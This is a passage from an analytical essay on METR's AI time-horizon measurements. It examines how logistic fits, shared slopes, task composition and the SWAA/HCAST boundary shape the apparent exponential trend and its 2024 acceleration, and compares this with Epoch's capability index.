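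The shift is only 12% here because the suite has tasks on both sides of the horizon. It can be larger for a model whose horizon is near the length of the suite's longest tasks. METR (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the predicted failure rate on a 10-second task is about 1 in 4,300. With a slope of 0.6, it is about 1 in 150. A few careless failures on easy tasks therefore make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve can fall to 50% success at a longer task length. So the number of 10-second tasks in the suite can affect whether METR's estimate for a model is nine hours or twelve.

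In other cases the choice of curve matters less. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's logistic curve with an exponential one on mathematical programming problems. Both curves gave similar model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. According to the study, the horizons still depend on the choice of human times, the type of problem and the mix of attempts available for each model.

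The thought experiment also removed tasks at random, but in practice the tasks added to or removed from a suite may be easier or harder than others of the same length. METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 publicly available tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because all five RE-Bench tasks are public and were removed. Opus 4.6 had passed 86–100% of its attempts on each of four of them, whereas a slope of 0.6 and a 12-hour horizon imply about 56% for an eight-hour task. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR notes that the model is generally strong at this kind of optimisation problem.

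METR changed the suite more thoroughly for version 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and METR describes the growth trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

A success rate "on two-hour tasks" is an average over a particular collection of two-hour tasks. METR (2026) acknowledges that the wider set of tasks its suite represents is not well defined, and that reasonable ways of extrapolating to tasks lasting months or years could give quite different trends. For example, METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others.

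### Is the logarithmic scale circular?

The commenter who pointed out the importance of dates worried more about the logarithms than about the logistic curve. METR assumes that the logarithm of task length is the natural scale for competence and then finds that competence rises steadily on that scale, which the commenter called "a bit circular".

Gregory Lewis raised a related objection in the same discussion. If people timed the tasks in many other benchmarks and found their lengths were also log-distributed, steady gains on those benchmarks would also translate into exponential growth in time horizons. In that case, he wrote, "maybe too much is being proven".

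Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, replied that a benchmark needs task lengths spanning many orders of magnitude, and that their exact distribution matters less. METR had deliberately built a suite with a wide range, and found empirically that success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time. Kwa added that the conversion would not produce an exponential on every benchmark, because many cover too narrow a range of lengths and in some, task length barely predicts difficulty.

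The measured horizons span a wide enough range to test for exponential growth in ordinary minutes. On the original suite, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Linear growth between those dates would have added about 15 minutes a year, giving GPT-4 a horizon of about an hour in March 2023. METR measured about 5 minutes. Uncertainty about the exact curve or the spacing of the tasks is far too small to explain that difference.

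The logarithm is still built into the curve that METR uses to estimate each horizon. Another commenter avoided this curve by estimating each model's success rate at a given task length using only tasks of similar length. The confidence intervals were wider, but the overall trend was similar.

Kwa also gave a reason to measure task length on a logarithmic scale. People naturally break a complex task into several simpler ones. For example, getting groceries means driving to the shop, shopping and driving home. If each level of complexity combines three tasks from the level below, each level takes three times as long as the one before, and a task four levels up takes 81 times as long. This makes the scale plausible, but it doesn't show that difficulty for AI models rises by the same amount with each level.

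Lewis has since broadened his objection. In *General capability*, he writes the horizon as roughly 10 raised to the power of a constant times the total score. (On the idealised suite, with the horizon in seconds, the constant is about 5.) He argues that the steep curve of time horizons and the nearly straight line of the Epoch index are "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis", and that neither axis measures capability in equal units. If capability were proportional to the horizon in hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined.

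Kwa's reply doesn't answer this, and he doesn't claim that a model with twice the horizon is twice as useful. He said he wouldn't be surprised if doubling the horizon made work only about 1.2 times faster on tasks much longer than the horizon. The task lengths can support the claim that horizons grow exponentially, but not the broader claim that capability does.

As shash42 argues, steady gains in score and exponential growth in the horizon are the same result in different units, provided that the suite covers a wide range of task lengths spread on a log scale and the success curve is sound. The stronger claim, that METR's method guarantees the exponential, is wrong. The spacing of the tasks can't produce the exponential alone, so a critic who wants to reject it has to challenge the scores, the human times or the success curve.

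## Horizons recomputed from total scores alone

In December 2025, shash42 tried to reproduce METR's trend without looking at which tasks each model had passed. The calculation in *How to game the METR plot* uses each model's overall accuracy on HCAST, how long the tasks take humans, and a slope of 0.7 for every model. The resulting horizons also rose roughly exponentially. As shash42 points out, the calculation would give a model the same horizon even if it had failed the short tasks and passed the long ones.

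METR had made a similar calculation five months earlier for benchmarks that publish only an overall score, using the average slope from its own suite. It warned that the errors can be large when a model's horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length, and it recommended this method only when a benchmark's results are too coarse for a proper fit.

The warning matters for HCAST, which covers a narrower range of task lengths than METR's full suite. Suppose its tasks were exactly log-uniform from one minute to 30 hours, and the best accuracy rose by 10 points a year, from 30% to 70%. The score formula would then give these horizons:

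| Assumed slope | Horizon at 30% | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 70% | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 min | 42 min | 6 hours | 237 days |
| 0.7 | 7 min | 42 min | 4¼ hours | 282 days |
| 1 | 8.5 min | 42 min | 3½ hours | 315 days |

Growth is close to exponential in every row. With a slope of 0.7, for example, each 10-point gain multiplies the horizon by 2.4 or 2.5. But the choice of slope changes the doubling time by up to a third, so a calculation like shash42's is better evidence for the shape of the trend than for its speed.

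Besides the logistic curve, shash42 blamed the choice of models and tasks for the trend. METR adds a model to the plot only when it expects that model to advance the frontier, and AI companies train their models on tasks like those in the suite. Leaving out weaker models can't hide a slowdown, because the next record would still come later and METR would plot it at its real date. Training on similar tasks is a more serious problem, because it could explain why scores kept rising and it makes them a worse guide to other kinds of work, but it affects the score and the horizon equally.

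### Replacing the logistic curve

A METR employee tested shash42's diagnosis by replacing the logistic curve with a straight line, fitted to each model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. A straight line describes a probability poorly because it eventually goes above 100% and below 0%. Some fits were so bad that the error bars became huge, but the horizons still grew exponentially.

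The employee said the trend requires task lengths spread out on a log scale, steadily rising scores, and models that find longer tasks harder in a fairly consistent way. Without that consistency, a single number like the 50% horizon wouldn't be a reasonable summary of a model's results.

shash42 replied that a straight line isn't very different from a logistic curve in its effect on the horizon. This is fair, because both assume that success declines steadily with the logarithm of task length, and both let results on very short tasks influence the estimate for long ones.

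Another commenter had run local regressions, which are a stronger test. The commenter estimated a model's success rate at each point on a fine grid of task lengths (one minute, two minutes, three minutes and so on), using tasks of similar length. The model's confidence set contained every length at which the data couldn't rule out a 50% success rate, and the commenter plotted the median of the set as the horizon. With this method, a model's failures on ten-second tasks don't affect its estimated success rate at one hour.

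The commenter explained that changing an estimate by 75–150% doesn't affect the trend because the chart is logarithmic. On METR's original suite, the horizon grew about 2,800-fold between GPT-2 and o3, which is more than 11 doublings. An estimate that is too high by a factor of two moves one point by only one doubling.

These replies show that shash42 was wrong about the cause, but they don't undermine the calculation from total scores. If several different curves produce much the same trend, most of the information must come from the successes and task lengths they all share. Commenters also asked METR to update its public data for more checks, and in January 2026 METR posted the data for both versions of its suite.

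### Plotting horizons against scores

In his August 2026 essay, Gregory Lewis plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its raw score. The relationship is close to a straight line, with the score rising by about 6 points for each doubling of the horizon, which is the rate expected from the idealised log-uniform suite.

He also plotted raw scores against release dates. The chart looks much like METR's chart of horizons on a logarithmic scale, with a roughly straight line until about 2024 and a steeper one afterwards. So the two charts don't independently confirm that progress sped up. If something about the tasks made scores rise faster in 2024, horizon growth would have sped up too.

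The line of horizons against scores bends slightly at a score of about 25%. Lewis attributes the bend to the transition from SWAA tasks to HCAST tasks. Few tasks in the original suite fall between the two in length, so a model's horizon can double about four times in that range while its score rises only a little, which is faster growth per point than among the HCAST tasks.

In the discussion of shash42's post, Lewis had contrasted the close scores of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the large gaps between their horizons. Converting the three scores with the formula for the idealised suite, again with a slope of 0.7, shows how much of these gaps comes from the scores alone:

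| Model | Raw score | Horizon from the score alone | METR's horizon (original suite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66% | 38 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 63 min | 138 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 121 min | 289 min |

Calculated from total scores alone, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 1.9 times GPT-5's and 3.2 times o3's. METR's fitted horizons give ratios of 2.1 and 3.1. The idealised suite therefore closely reproduces the gaps between the models without any information about which tasks they passed.

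However, the three horizons it gives are all too short, by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5, because the task lengths in METR's real suite aren't evenly spread. Using the actual task lengths, as shash42 did, corrects this. The error barely affects the growth rate because it is about the same for each model.

Lewis suggested that sceptics such as Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, could have used a chart of the scores to argue that a year of rapidly growing investment had raised scores by only another 10 points. The chart of horizons, based on the same test results, shows a tripling over a similar period.

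Neither description is precise. The five-point gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 is eight or nine tasks out of the original 170. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. At 6 points per doubling, that range also corresponds to about five points. Kwa added that comparisons between models are a bit less uncertain than their separate error bars suggest, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks.

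### Why the score is almost enough

The likelihood that METR maximises explains why Lewis's points lie so close to a line. For a single model, with S again its success rate on a task, p the predicted rate, t the task's length and w its weight, the log-likelihood is

Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

The logistic curve makes log p − log(1 − p) equal to β(log h − log t). Substituting this gives

β log h × Σ wS − β × Σ wS log t + Σ w log(1 − p)

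The last sum depends on h, β, the task lengths and the weights, but not on the model's results. The results therefore enter the calculation only through two totals:

A = Σ wS

B = Σ wS log t

A is the model's weighted score. B gives more credit for passing longer tasks. Dividing B by A gives the logarithm of the geometric mean length of the tasks the model passed.

If β is fixed in advance, as in shash42's calculation, the middle term, −βB, doesn't depend on h, so it can't affect which h fits best. This makes A a *sufficient statistic* for the horizon, meaning that once A is known, the rest of the model's results can't change the estimate. If all models attempt the same tasks, a single table converts every possible score into a horizon.

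The result is almost the same if the models share a slope that has to be estimated. A model's own B then affects its horizon only through the shared slope, and with a couple of dozen models in the fit, that effect is small.

With a separate slope for each model, B matters as well. Two models with the same score can then have different 50% horizons, as three more invented models show. Each makes eight attempts at four tasks and passes 24 times out of 32:

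| | Steep model | Flat model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes at 4 minutes | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Passes at 16 minutes | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Passes at 64 minutes | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Passes at 256 minutes | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Typical length of a passed task | 18 min | 24 min | 57 min |
| Horizon with a shared slope of 1 | 2¾ hours | 2¾ hours | 2¾ hours |
| Horizon with its own slope | 2¼ hours | 5¾ hours | none |

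With a shared slope, all three models have the same horizon because they have the same score. With separate slopes, the flat model's horizon is more than twice the steep model's, but its 80% horizon is shorter, at about 25 minutes compared with about an hour for the steep model. The reversed model does better on longer tasks, so its curve rises with task length and it has no meaningful horizon. This is the case shash42 had in mind, and we can detect it only from the breakdown by task.

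The flat model's advantage comes from extrapolation. Both models score well above 50%, so their curves reach 50% near or beyond the longest task, where the suite has little data. As a result, a small change in slope changes the horizon a lot. The two models in the earlier example, which scored exactly 50%, also had different slopes, but their horizons were equal because their curves crossed 50% in the middle of the suite.

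### One slope or many

Alex Barry of METR asked whether each model needs its own slope in March 2026, after finding the mistaken penalty that had been flattening METR's curves. The penalty pulled every slope towards zero, which made little sense, but pulling each slope towards the average for all models seemed more reasonable. Barry increased the strength of this pull towards the limit at which all models have the same slope, and found that the predictions kept improving.

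This is the shared-slope curve that did best in METR's test on held-out task families, though METR's usual method and some curves of quite different shapes did similarly well.

Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 models and a different split of the 79 task families. The shared slope was more accurate than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. The exception uses only the estimated horizons for success rates of about 50% and weights every task equally. On the same measure, the shared slope was more accurate under the two weightings that give less influence to tasks from large families.

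These results support shash42's use of a fixed slope, since a version of METR's method with one slope predicts unseen results slightly better than the original. In that version, a model's weighted score almost completely determines its horizon. The weights matter little here, as Barry found that removing them changed the horizons by less than 10%. Fithian also found that models' Rasch abilities, estimated with one shared slope, closely match METR's published horizons after rescaling.

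The choice of slope matters most for models near the top of the suite. Judging by Barry's adjusted figures, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours with its own slope and about 8 hours 20 minutes with the shared one. It is hard to tell whether the difference reflects the model's ability or noise in its results, though the tests on held-out tasks slightly favour noise.

But METR's average slope came from fits to the results on individual tasks, and Barry and Fithian estimated their shared slope by pooling such results from many models. Someone who knew only the total scores could calculate horizons for any slope, without being able to tell which slope was right.

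### What the results on individual tasks add

A breakdown by task can show patterns that neither a model's total score nor its horizon captures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes on the original suite. According to shash42, it passed about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but none at tasks of two to four hours. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking. If so, the drop reflects the subject of those six tasks more than their length.

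A commenter took a similar look at Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon seemed to be about four and a half months ahead of the trend. By eye, the commenter judged its success rate to be about a month ahead of trend on tasks of two to four hours, on trend for four to eight hours, and about three months ahead for eight to 16 hours. The commenter concluded that the model was really only a month or two ahead and that much of the jump came from the curve fitting. However, the fitted slopes can't explain Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5, since the scores alone imply nearly the same lead, and a handful of extra passes is enough to produce it.

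Fithian calculates that if each attempt were independent and the shared-slope curve gave the right probabilities, models would pass all their attempts or fail all of them on about 60% of tasks. In METR's data, they did so 83% of the time. After a model's first attempt at a task, its later results on that task are therefore much more predictable than the curve suggests. Eight attempts at one task also provide much less evidence than single attempts at eight different tasks.

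The most important check is whether longer tasks are harder for the models, because a calculation with a fixed slope assumes that they are. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues plotted the models' average success rate on each task against the logarithm of the time it takes a human. A straight line through the plot had an R² of 0.83, so it accounted for 83% of the variation between tasks. shash42 objected that the line fitted well only for the SWAA tasks, which take less than a minute, and guessed that a line through the longer tasks alone would be almost vertical.

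Another commenter downloaded METR's data and tried it:

| Tasks included | Change in success rate per doubling of length | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All | −7.2 points | 0.83 |
| HCAST and RE-Bench | −7.6 points | 0.51 |
| HCAST only | −7.7 points | 0.48 |

Without the SWAA tasks, the line is almost exactly as steep. Among tasks longer than a minute, each doubling of length still lowers the average success rate by 7 to 8 points. The same commenter also checked the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the tasks and so doesn't assume a straight line. It weakened from −0.90 to −0.71, but longer tasks still clearly tend to be harder.

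But R² fell sharply, and shash42 wasn't sure how to interpret this. Kwa explained that R² naturally falls when the data cover a narrower range of lengths. If every task in a suite took 47 minutes, models would still do better on some tasks than on others, but none of that variation could come from length, so R² would be zero even if length mattered a great deal in general.

Kwa wrote that METR had created SWAA partly for this reason. Its very short tasks tested whether longer tasks really are harder for models. Adding them should raise R² if so, but would have lowered it if models were no better at short tasks than at long ones.

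On a log-uniform suite, the narrower range would explain roughly half the observed fall in R². Removing every task under a minute reduces the range from about 17 doublings to 11, and if the steepness of the line and the scatter around it stayed the same, R² would drop from 0.83 to about 0.67. The effect is larger in METR's suite because most of the SWAA tasks are clustered far from the rest, which stretches the range more than evenly spread tasks would. Kwa's explanation is therefore sound, though the thread doesn't establish that it accounts for the whole fall.

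The horizons of recent models depend little on SWAA. Barry found that dropping it changed the results by less than 10%. In the original paper's exploratory analysis without SWAA, horizons grew about 20% faster over 2023–2025 than in the main trend since 2019.

An R² of about 0.5 leaves a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. If the longer tasks were spread log-uniformly from one minute to 30 hours, a task's average success rate would typically differ from the fitted line by about 23 points. The line falls by less than 8 points each time task length doubles, so 23 points is equivalent to about three doublings. A one-hour task could easily be as hard for the models as a typical eight-hour task, or as easy as a typical task that takes people seven or eight minutes.

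## Whether equal steps on the horizon scale mean equal steps in difficulty

METR's curve treats every doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty. If doublings in one part of the range add less difficulty than elsewhere, models need less improvement to double their horizon there. Horizon growth could then speed up or slow down even while the models improved at a steady pace.

Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, checked the assumption in October 2026, using METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They accept that horizons have grown exponentially, and ask how much of an increase in difficulty a given step on the chart represents.

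### From human time to difficulty

Thomas Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026 that a monotone spline, a smooth curve that either only rises or only falls, would be better than the less flexible logistic curve. But the suite had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters for each model. When Alex Barry tried separate splines for METR two months later, they predicted unseen results less well than the logistic curve with one shared slope.

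Nguyen and Fithian got around the shortage of tasks by fitting a single spline to all 26 models together:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

Here α is a model's ability, β is a slope that all models share, and f converts the human time t into difficulty for AI. A model's 50% time horizon is the value of t at which βf(t) equals α. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to the shared-slope logistic curve.

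Their second version also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Each task's difficulty is the average for its length, plus one adjustment for its family and another for the task itself. The model allows repeated attempts at a task to be correlated. It is an item-response model in which human time helps predict each task's difficulty.

To test both versions, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from curves fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways: the log score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes; the Brier score, which uses squared errors; and two scores that depend only on the estimated horizons near 50% and 80%. They used each score with three ways of weighting the task families, and both versions beat the shared-slope logistic curve in all 12 comparisons. Much of the gain came from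 models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual models the difference was small enough to be chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the models.

The fitted f rises in nearly a straight line over most of the range but is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In the raw results, the success rates of six models from around the time of GPT-4 also level off over those task lengths before falling again. The logistic curve does not follow this plateau, and for some of the six models the new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

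The flat stretch makes a jump in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Suppose, as a simplification of the real f, that each doubling of length adds one unit of difficulty outside the flat stretch but only a fifth of a unit inside it. A tenfold jump is 3.3 doublings, so the first jump takes an ability gain of about 0.7 units and the second takes 3.3. If each unit adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success, the smaller gain raises the chance of passing a task from 50% to 60%, and the larger one raises it from 50% to 88%.

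### Ability without the hours

The α in the formula measures a model's ability without reference to hours. Nguyen and Fithian call it Rasch ability, after the item-response model in which all test-takers share one slope. They rescaled the abilities from their second version to fit the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible, with an R² of 0.996. METR's horizons are closer to these abilities than to the time horizons from the same version.

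METR's method may therefore be estimating general ability on the suite and labeling the scale in hours. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if f is curved, the result shouldn't be called a time horizon, though it may still be a valuable measurement.

With one shared slope, a model's ability and its METR-style horizon both depend almost entirely on its total score, so they were bound to rank the models similarly. The relationship between them could still have been curved, but it came out straight because the flat stretch is short and each ability estimate draws on the whole suite. If the horizons are spread over about 15 doublings, an R² of 0.996 means they typically differ from the straight line by only about a quarter of a doubling.

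For a model with a 10-minute horizon, METR's chart shows fairly accurately how the model compares with others, but it is less reliable about the length of task the model completes half the time.

Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why the nearly straight relationship should continue beyond the suite's 30-hour limit. If difficulty levels off again among tasks that take people weeks, a small gain in ability could multiply the horizon several times over. If difficulty rises more steeply there, models could improve a lot while the horizon barely grew. A straight-line fit wouldn't reveal either change, so they recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons.

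### Why growth sped up in 2024

The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. The doubling rate therefore rose from about 1.6 to 3.3 doublings a year.

The flat stretch might have caused the speed-up. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in early 2025, so the best models crossed the flat stretch during the speed-up. In the invented example, a model that gains two units of ability a year normally doubles its horizon every six months, but takes less than five months to go from 2 minutes to 30.

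If this explanation were right, growth should have returned to its old pace once horizons passed 30 minutes, but it didn't. Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under 12 hours, another three and a half doublings. The Rasch abilities are also evidence against the explanation, because they allow for the flat stretch yet follow METR's horizons so closely that they must speed up at the same time.

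Lewis proposes that the cause is the change from SWAA tasks to HCAST tasks. The line relating scores to horizons bends at this change, at a score of about 25%, and Lewis observes that progress over time speeds up at about the same score. If HCAST separates models more sharply than SWAA does, steady progress would produce a slow rise through the SWAA tasks and a faster one through the HCAST tasks.

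He expects HCAST to separate models more sharply because its tasks resemble chains of the small actions that SWAA tests one at a time. Two models that get a single action right 98% and 99% of the time are almost indistinguishable on one action, but on a chain of 50 the first succeeds 36% of the time and the second 61%.

This shows that long tasks separate strong models better than short tasks do, while the reverse is true for weak models. If one model gets a single action right 40% of the time and another 60%, they are 20 points apart on SWAA-like tasks, but both would score practically zero on the chain. The example doesn't establish that steady progress would look slower on SWAA over the whole period.

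Lewis also cites three results from METR's data:

- The logistic curve predicts more success on very short tasks than models achieve.
- The growth trend without SWAA is steeper than the main trend.
- Turning Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks into successes lowers its horizon from 12 hours to 9.

He explains the last result by saying that one slope has to fit both collections, and that the short tasks keep it low until Opus 4.6 passes them all.

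Careless failures on trivial tasks would also explain the first and last results. Barry tried allowing for them by capping the predicted success rate at 99.5%, and on METR's data the capped curve predicted unseen results about as well as the ordinary one. If success on SWAA tasks depends only weakly on ability, failures on them should keep falling slowly as models improve, whereas careless failures could stay at a roughly constant rate.

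The steeper trend without SWAA is also weak evidence, because it covers only 2023–2025, while the main trend goes back to 2019. If progress sped up in 2024, the shorter period would show faster growth with or without SWAA. The difference is also small, with the two growth rates agreeing to within 11% in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the preprint of METR's original paper.

### Steeper tasks or closer tasks

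One collection of tasks can separate models more sharply than another either because success on each task rises more steeply as models improve, or because the tasks are closer together in difficulty, so models master many of them in quick succession.

Steeper tasks alone can't explain the lasting acceleration in METR's horizons. Take the idealised log-uniform suite again, with a slope of 0.7 for tasks under a minute and 1.4 for longer ones, and let each doubling of length add the same difficulty throughout. Ignoring the ends of the suite, the rate at which the score rises with ability is its usual value multiplied by

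1 + σ(1.4u) − σ(0.7u)

where u is the natural logarithm of the model's horizon in minutes. With a 15-second horizon, the score rises about 15% more slowly than usual. At four minutes it rises about 15% faster, but by four hours the difference has shrunk to 2%. The steeper slope makes models fail more reliably on tasks beyond their horizon and pass more reliably on tasks within it, and once the horizon is well past the joint, these effects nearly cancel.

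If the rate of improvement were constant, horizon growth would rise from threefold to tenfold a year and stay there only if each doubling of task length in HCAST added about half as much difficulty as a doubling in SWAA.

Nguyen and Fithian's R² of 0.996 can't settle whether Lewis is right. Their study estimates difficulty at every length, but both of its versions use one β for every task. If HCAST tasks responded twice as strongly to ability as SWAA tasks, a given improvement would appear twice as large in the fit once models reached HCAST, and so would the differences in difficulty between HCAST tasks. So if HCAST tasks were also half as far apart in difficulty, METR's horizons and the Rasch abilities would speed up by the same factor and still agree.

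The timing is a bigger problem for his explanation. SWAA's longest tasks take about 30 seconds, and GPT-4's horizon was already several times that in March 2023. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another LessWrong post, estimates when the trend changed by repeatedly removing a random fifth of the models and fitting a line with one bend to the rest. The median date was late April 2024, and half of the estimates fell between late February and early May. The best models' horizons had therefore been longer than any SWAA task for about a year before growth sped up.

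METR's January 2026 doubling times also indicate that at least part of the speed-up occurred within the HCAST range. The doubling time was shorter for models since 2024 than for models since 2023, and the leading models in both periods had horizons of several minutes or more. The joint between SWAA and HCAST could have a somewhat delayed effect, because a model with a four-minute horizon still fails some SWAA tasks, and the difference between the two doubling times comes only from a few models released in 2023. Even so, the joint seems to explain only part of the speed-up.

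Errors in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks could also exaggerate the later growth. Kwa passed on a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that most of the longer tasks have no recorded time from a person who completed them, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the measured acceleration in 2025. For example, the horizon doubled about every 100 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. If the tasks that determine Opus 4.6's horizon take people half as long as METR estimates, the doubling time would be nearer 140 days.

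### The same argument about the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that it rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but advises caution about the estimates from before 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* calls this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024.

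Lewis doubts that the two measures confirm each other. The index treats each benchmark as a single test item with its own difficulty and *discrimination*, which is how sharply scores on it rise with ability. When he ran Epoch's code, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones. The ratio rose to about 2 when he removed a penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero. Many of the new benchmarks test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. These are strengths of *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. He thinks both measures may have sped up because researchers began "giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models".

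The index estimates each benchmark's discrimination separately and allows for it, so higher discrimination doesn't automatically inflate the index. For Lewis's explanation to hold, the newer benchmarks must also measure a somewhat different mix of abilities, one on which recent models are strong.

Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks might discriminate better while the index still measures progress correctly. Older benchmarks might also appear to discriminate poorly because most of the models tested are recent and score close to the maximum on them. He had to look up some release dates himself, and he didn't refit the index separately on the earlier and later benchmarks.

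### Reasoning models as the cause

The rival explanation is that AI progress really sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of trend on four measures: the Epoch index, METR's horizons, a combined maths index, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted each trend to the data before a cut-off date, used it to predict the following months, and repeated the test with later cut-offs.

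Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions for these three came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest, with horizons measured on a log scale. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. In a later analysis of its index, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

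WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained models for WeirdML's format, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It adds that a change would be hard to detect with about a year of data from before reasoning models. Lewis answers that his account predicts no acceleration on WeirdML, because it is a single benchmark with low discrimination. He also points out that the maths index seems to bend less than the Epoch index. The maths index's only component from before 2024 has 30–40% lower discrimination than its others. He suggests that the size of a bend may depend on how much discrimination changes, though he admits that he may be seeing what he wants to see.

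The timing doesn't perfectly fit the explanation that reasoning models changed METR's trend. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, several months after the LessWrong estimate of when the trend changed, so some non-reasoning models were already on the faster trend. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggested that companies had started using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers before they released reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, was unusually good at software engineering for a non-reasoning model. The poster then fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and took the result as good evidence that reasoning was responsible, but allowed that reinforcement learning might have grown at the same time.

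Epoch AI likewise says that the two kinds of model aren't sharply distinct. Reinforcement learning, the use of more computing power when answering, and long written reasoning all spread within a few months of each other. The three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on maths and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, so progress on other work may not have accelerated.

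Neither METR nor Epoch appears to have published a reply to Lewis. He thanks Barry and Cunningham of METR and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch for comments on drafts, and says their help doesn't imply agreement.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A direct test would refit METR's data with one slope relating ability to success on SWAA tasks and another for HCAST tasks, estimate each task's difficulty, and plot the resulting abilities against release dates. If the 2024 bend disappeared and the new fit predicted unseen results better, that would support Lewis. Barry had listed separate slopes for tasks among the reasonable changes he had not yet tried for METR.

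There may be too little existing data for this test. Early models fail almost every HCAST task, and recent ones pass almost every SWAA task, so comparing the two slopes would depend on a few models in between and on the rare SWAA failures of strong models.

Fitting the trend to HCAST tasks alone would avoid the joint. If growth still sped up in 2024, the joint couldn't be the reason. This fit would have few models to work with too, because GPT-4 came out only about a year before the estimated change.

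Another approach is to compare reasoning and non-reasoning models with similar scores on the same tasks. A distorted scale would affect both kinds of model equally at a given score. If non-reasoning models kept improving at the old pace through the range where reasoning models advanced quickly, the faster growth would be due to the models rather than the scale. Epoch's separate trend lines suggest this, but reasoning models are mostly newer and stronger, so the two lines partly cover different ranges of the scale.

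The explanations also lead to different forecasts. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the faster growth to rising spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If the joint is responsible, the faster pace reflects steady progress measured on HCAST tasks, and it need not slow when spending does. This autumn The Information reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown hasn't shown up yet.

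New tasks would be better evidence than any reanalysis. METR could write tasks of a single kind that take people from 10 seconds to an hour, filling the gap between SWAA and HCAST, and test models from GPT-3 onwards on them. Steady progress on those tasks through 2024 would suggest that the original acceleration came from the way METR combined its task collections.

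## Whether other benchmarks show the same exponential

METR's suite covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its trend might be specific to those tasks. Other benchmarks can test this. Those with timed tasks should show exponential growth whether it comes automatically from converting scores into hours or from models getting better at longer work. The second explanation also predicts that independent benchmarks should roughly agree on the doubling time, so comparing doubling times is more informative than checking whether growth is exponential.

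The rates can differ because some benchmarks spread their task lengths much more widely than others. Take the idealised log-uniform suite from before, with a slope of 0.7, and compare it with a suite in which every task takes an hour:

| | Tasks from 1 second to 30 hours | Every task takes 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| If the horizon doubles every 131 days on both | Score rises about 17 points a year | Score rises about 33 points a year |
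| If the score rises 17 points a year on both | Horizon doubles about every 131 days | Horizon doubles about every 260 days |

These figures are for scores near 50%. So if horizons grow at a common rate, scores should rise about twice as fast on narrow benchmarks as on wide ones. If scores instead rise at a similar pace on every benchmark, horizons calculated from narrow benchmarks should grow more slowly than those from wide ones.

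Similar growth rates on benchmarks with very different spreads of task lengths would be hard to explain as an artefact. Different rates wouldn't show that METR's trend is an artefact, though, because models might really improve faster at maths than at driving.

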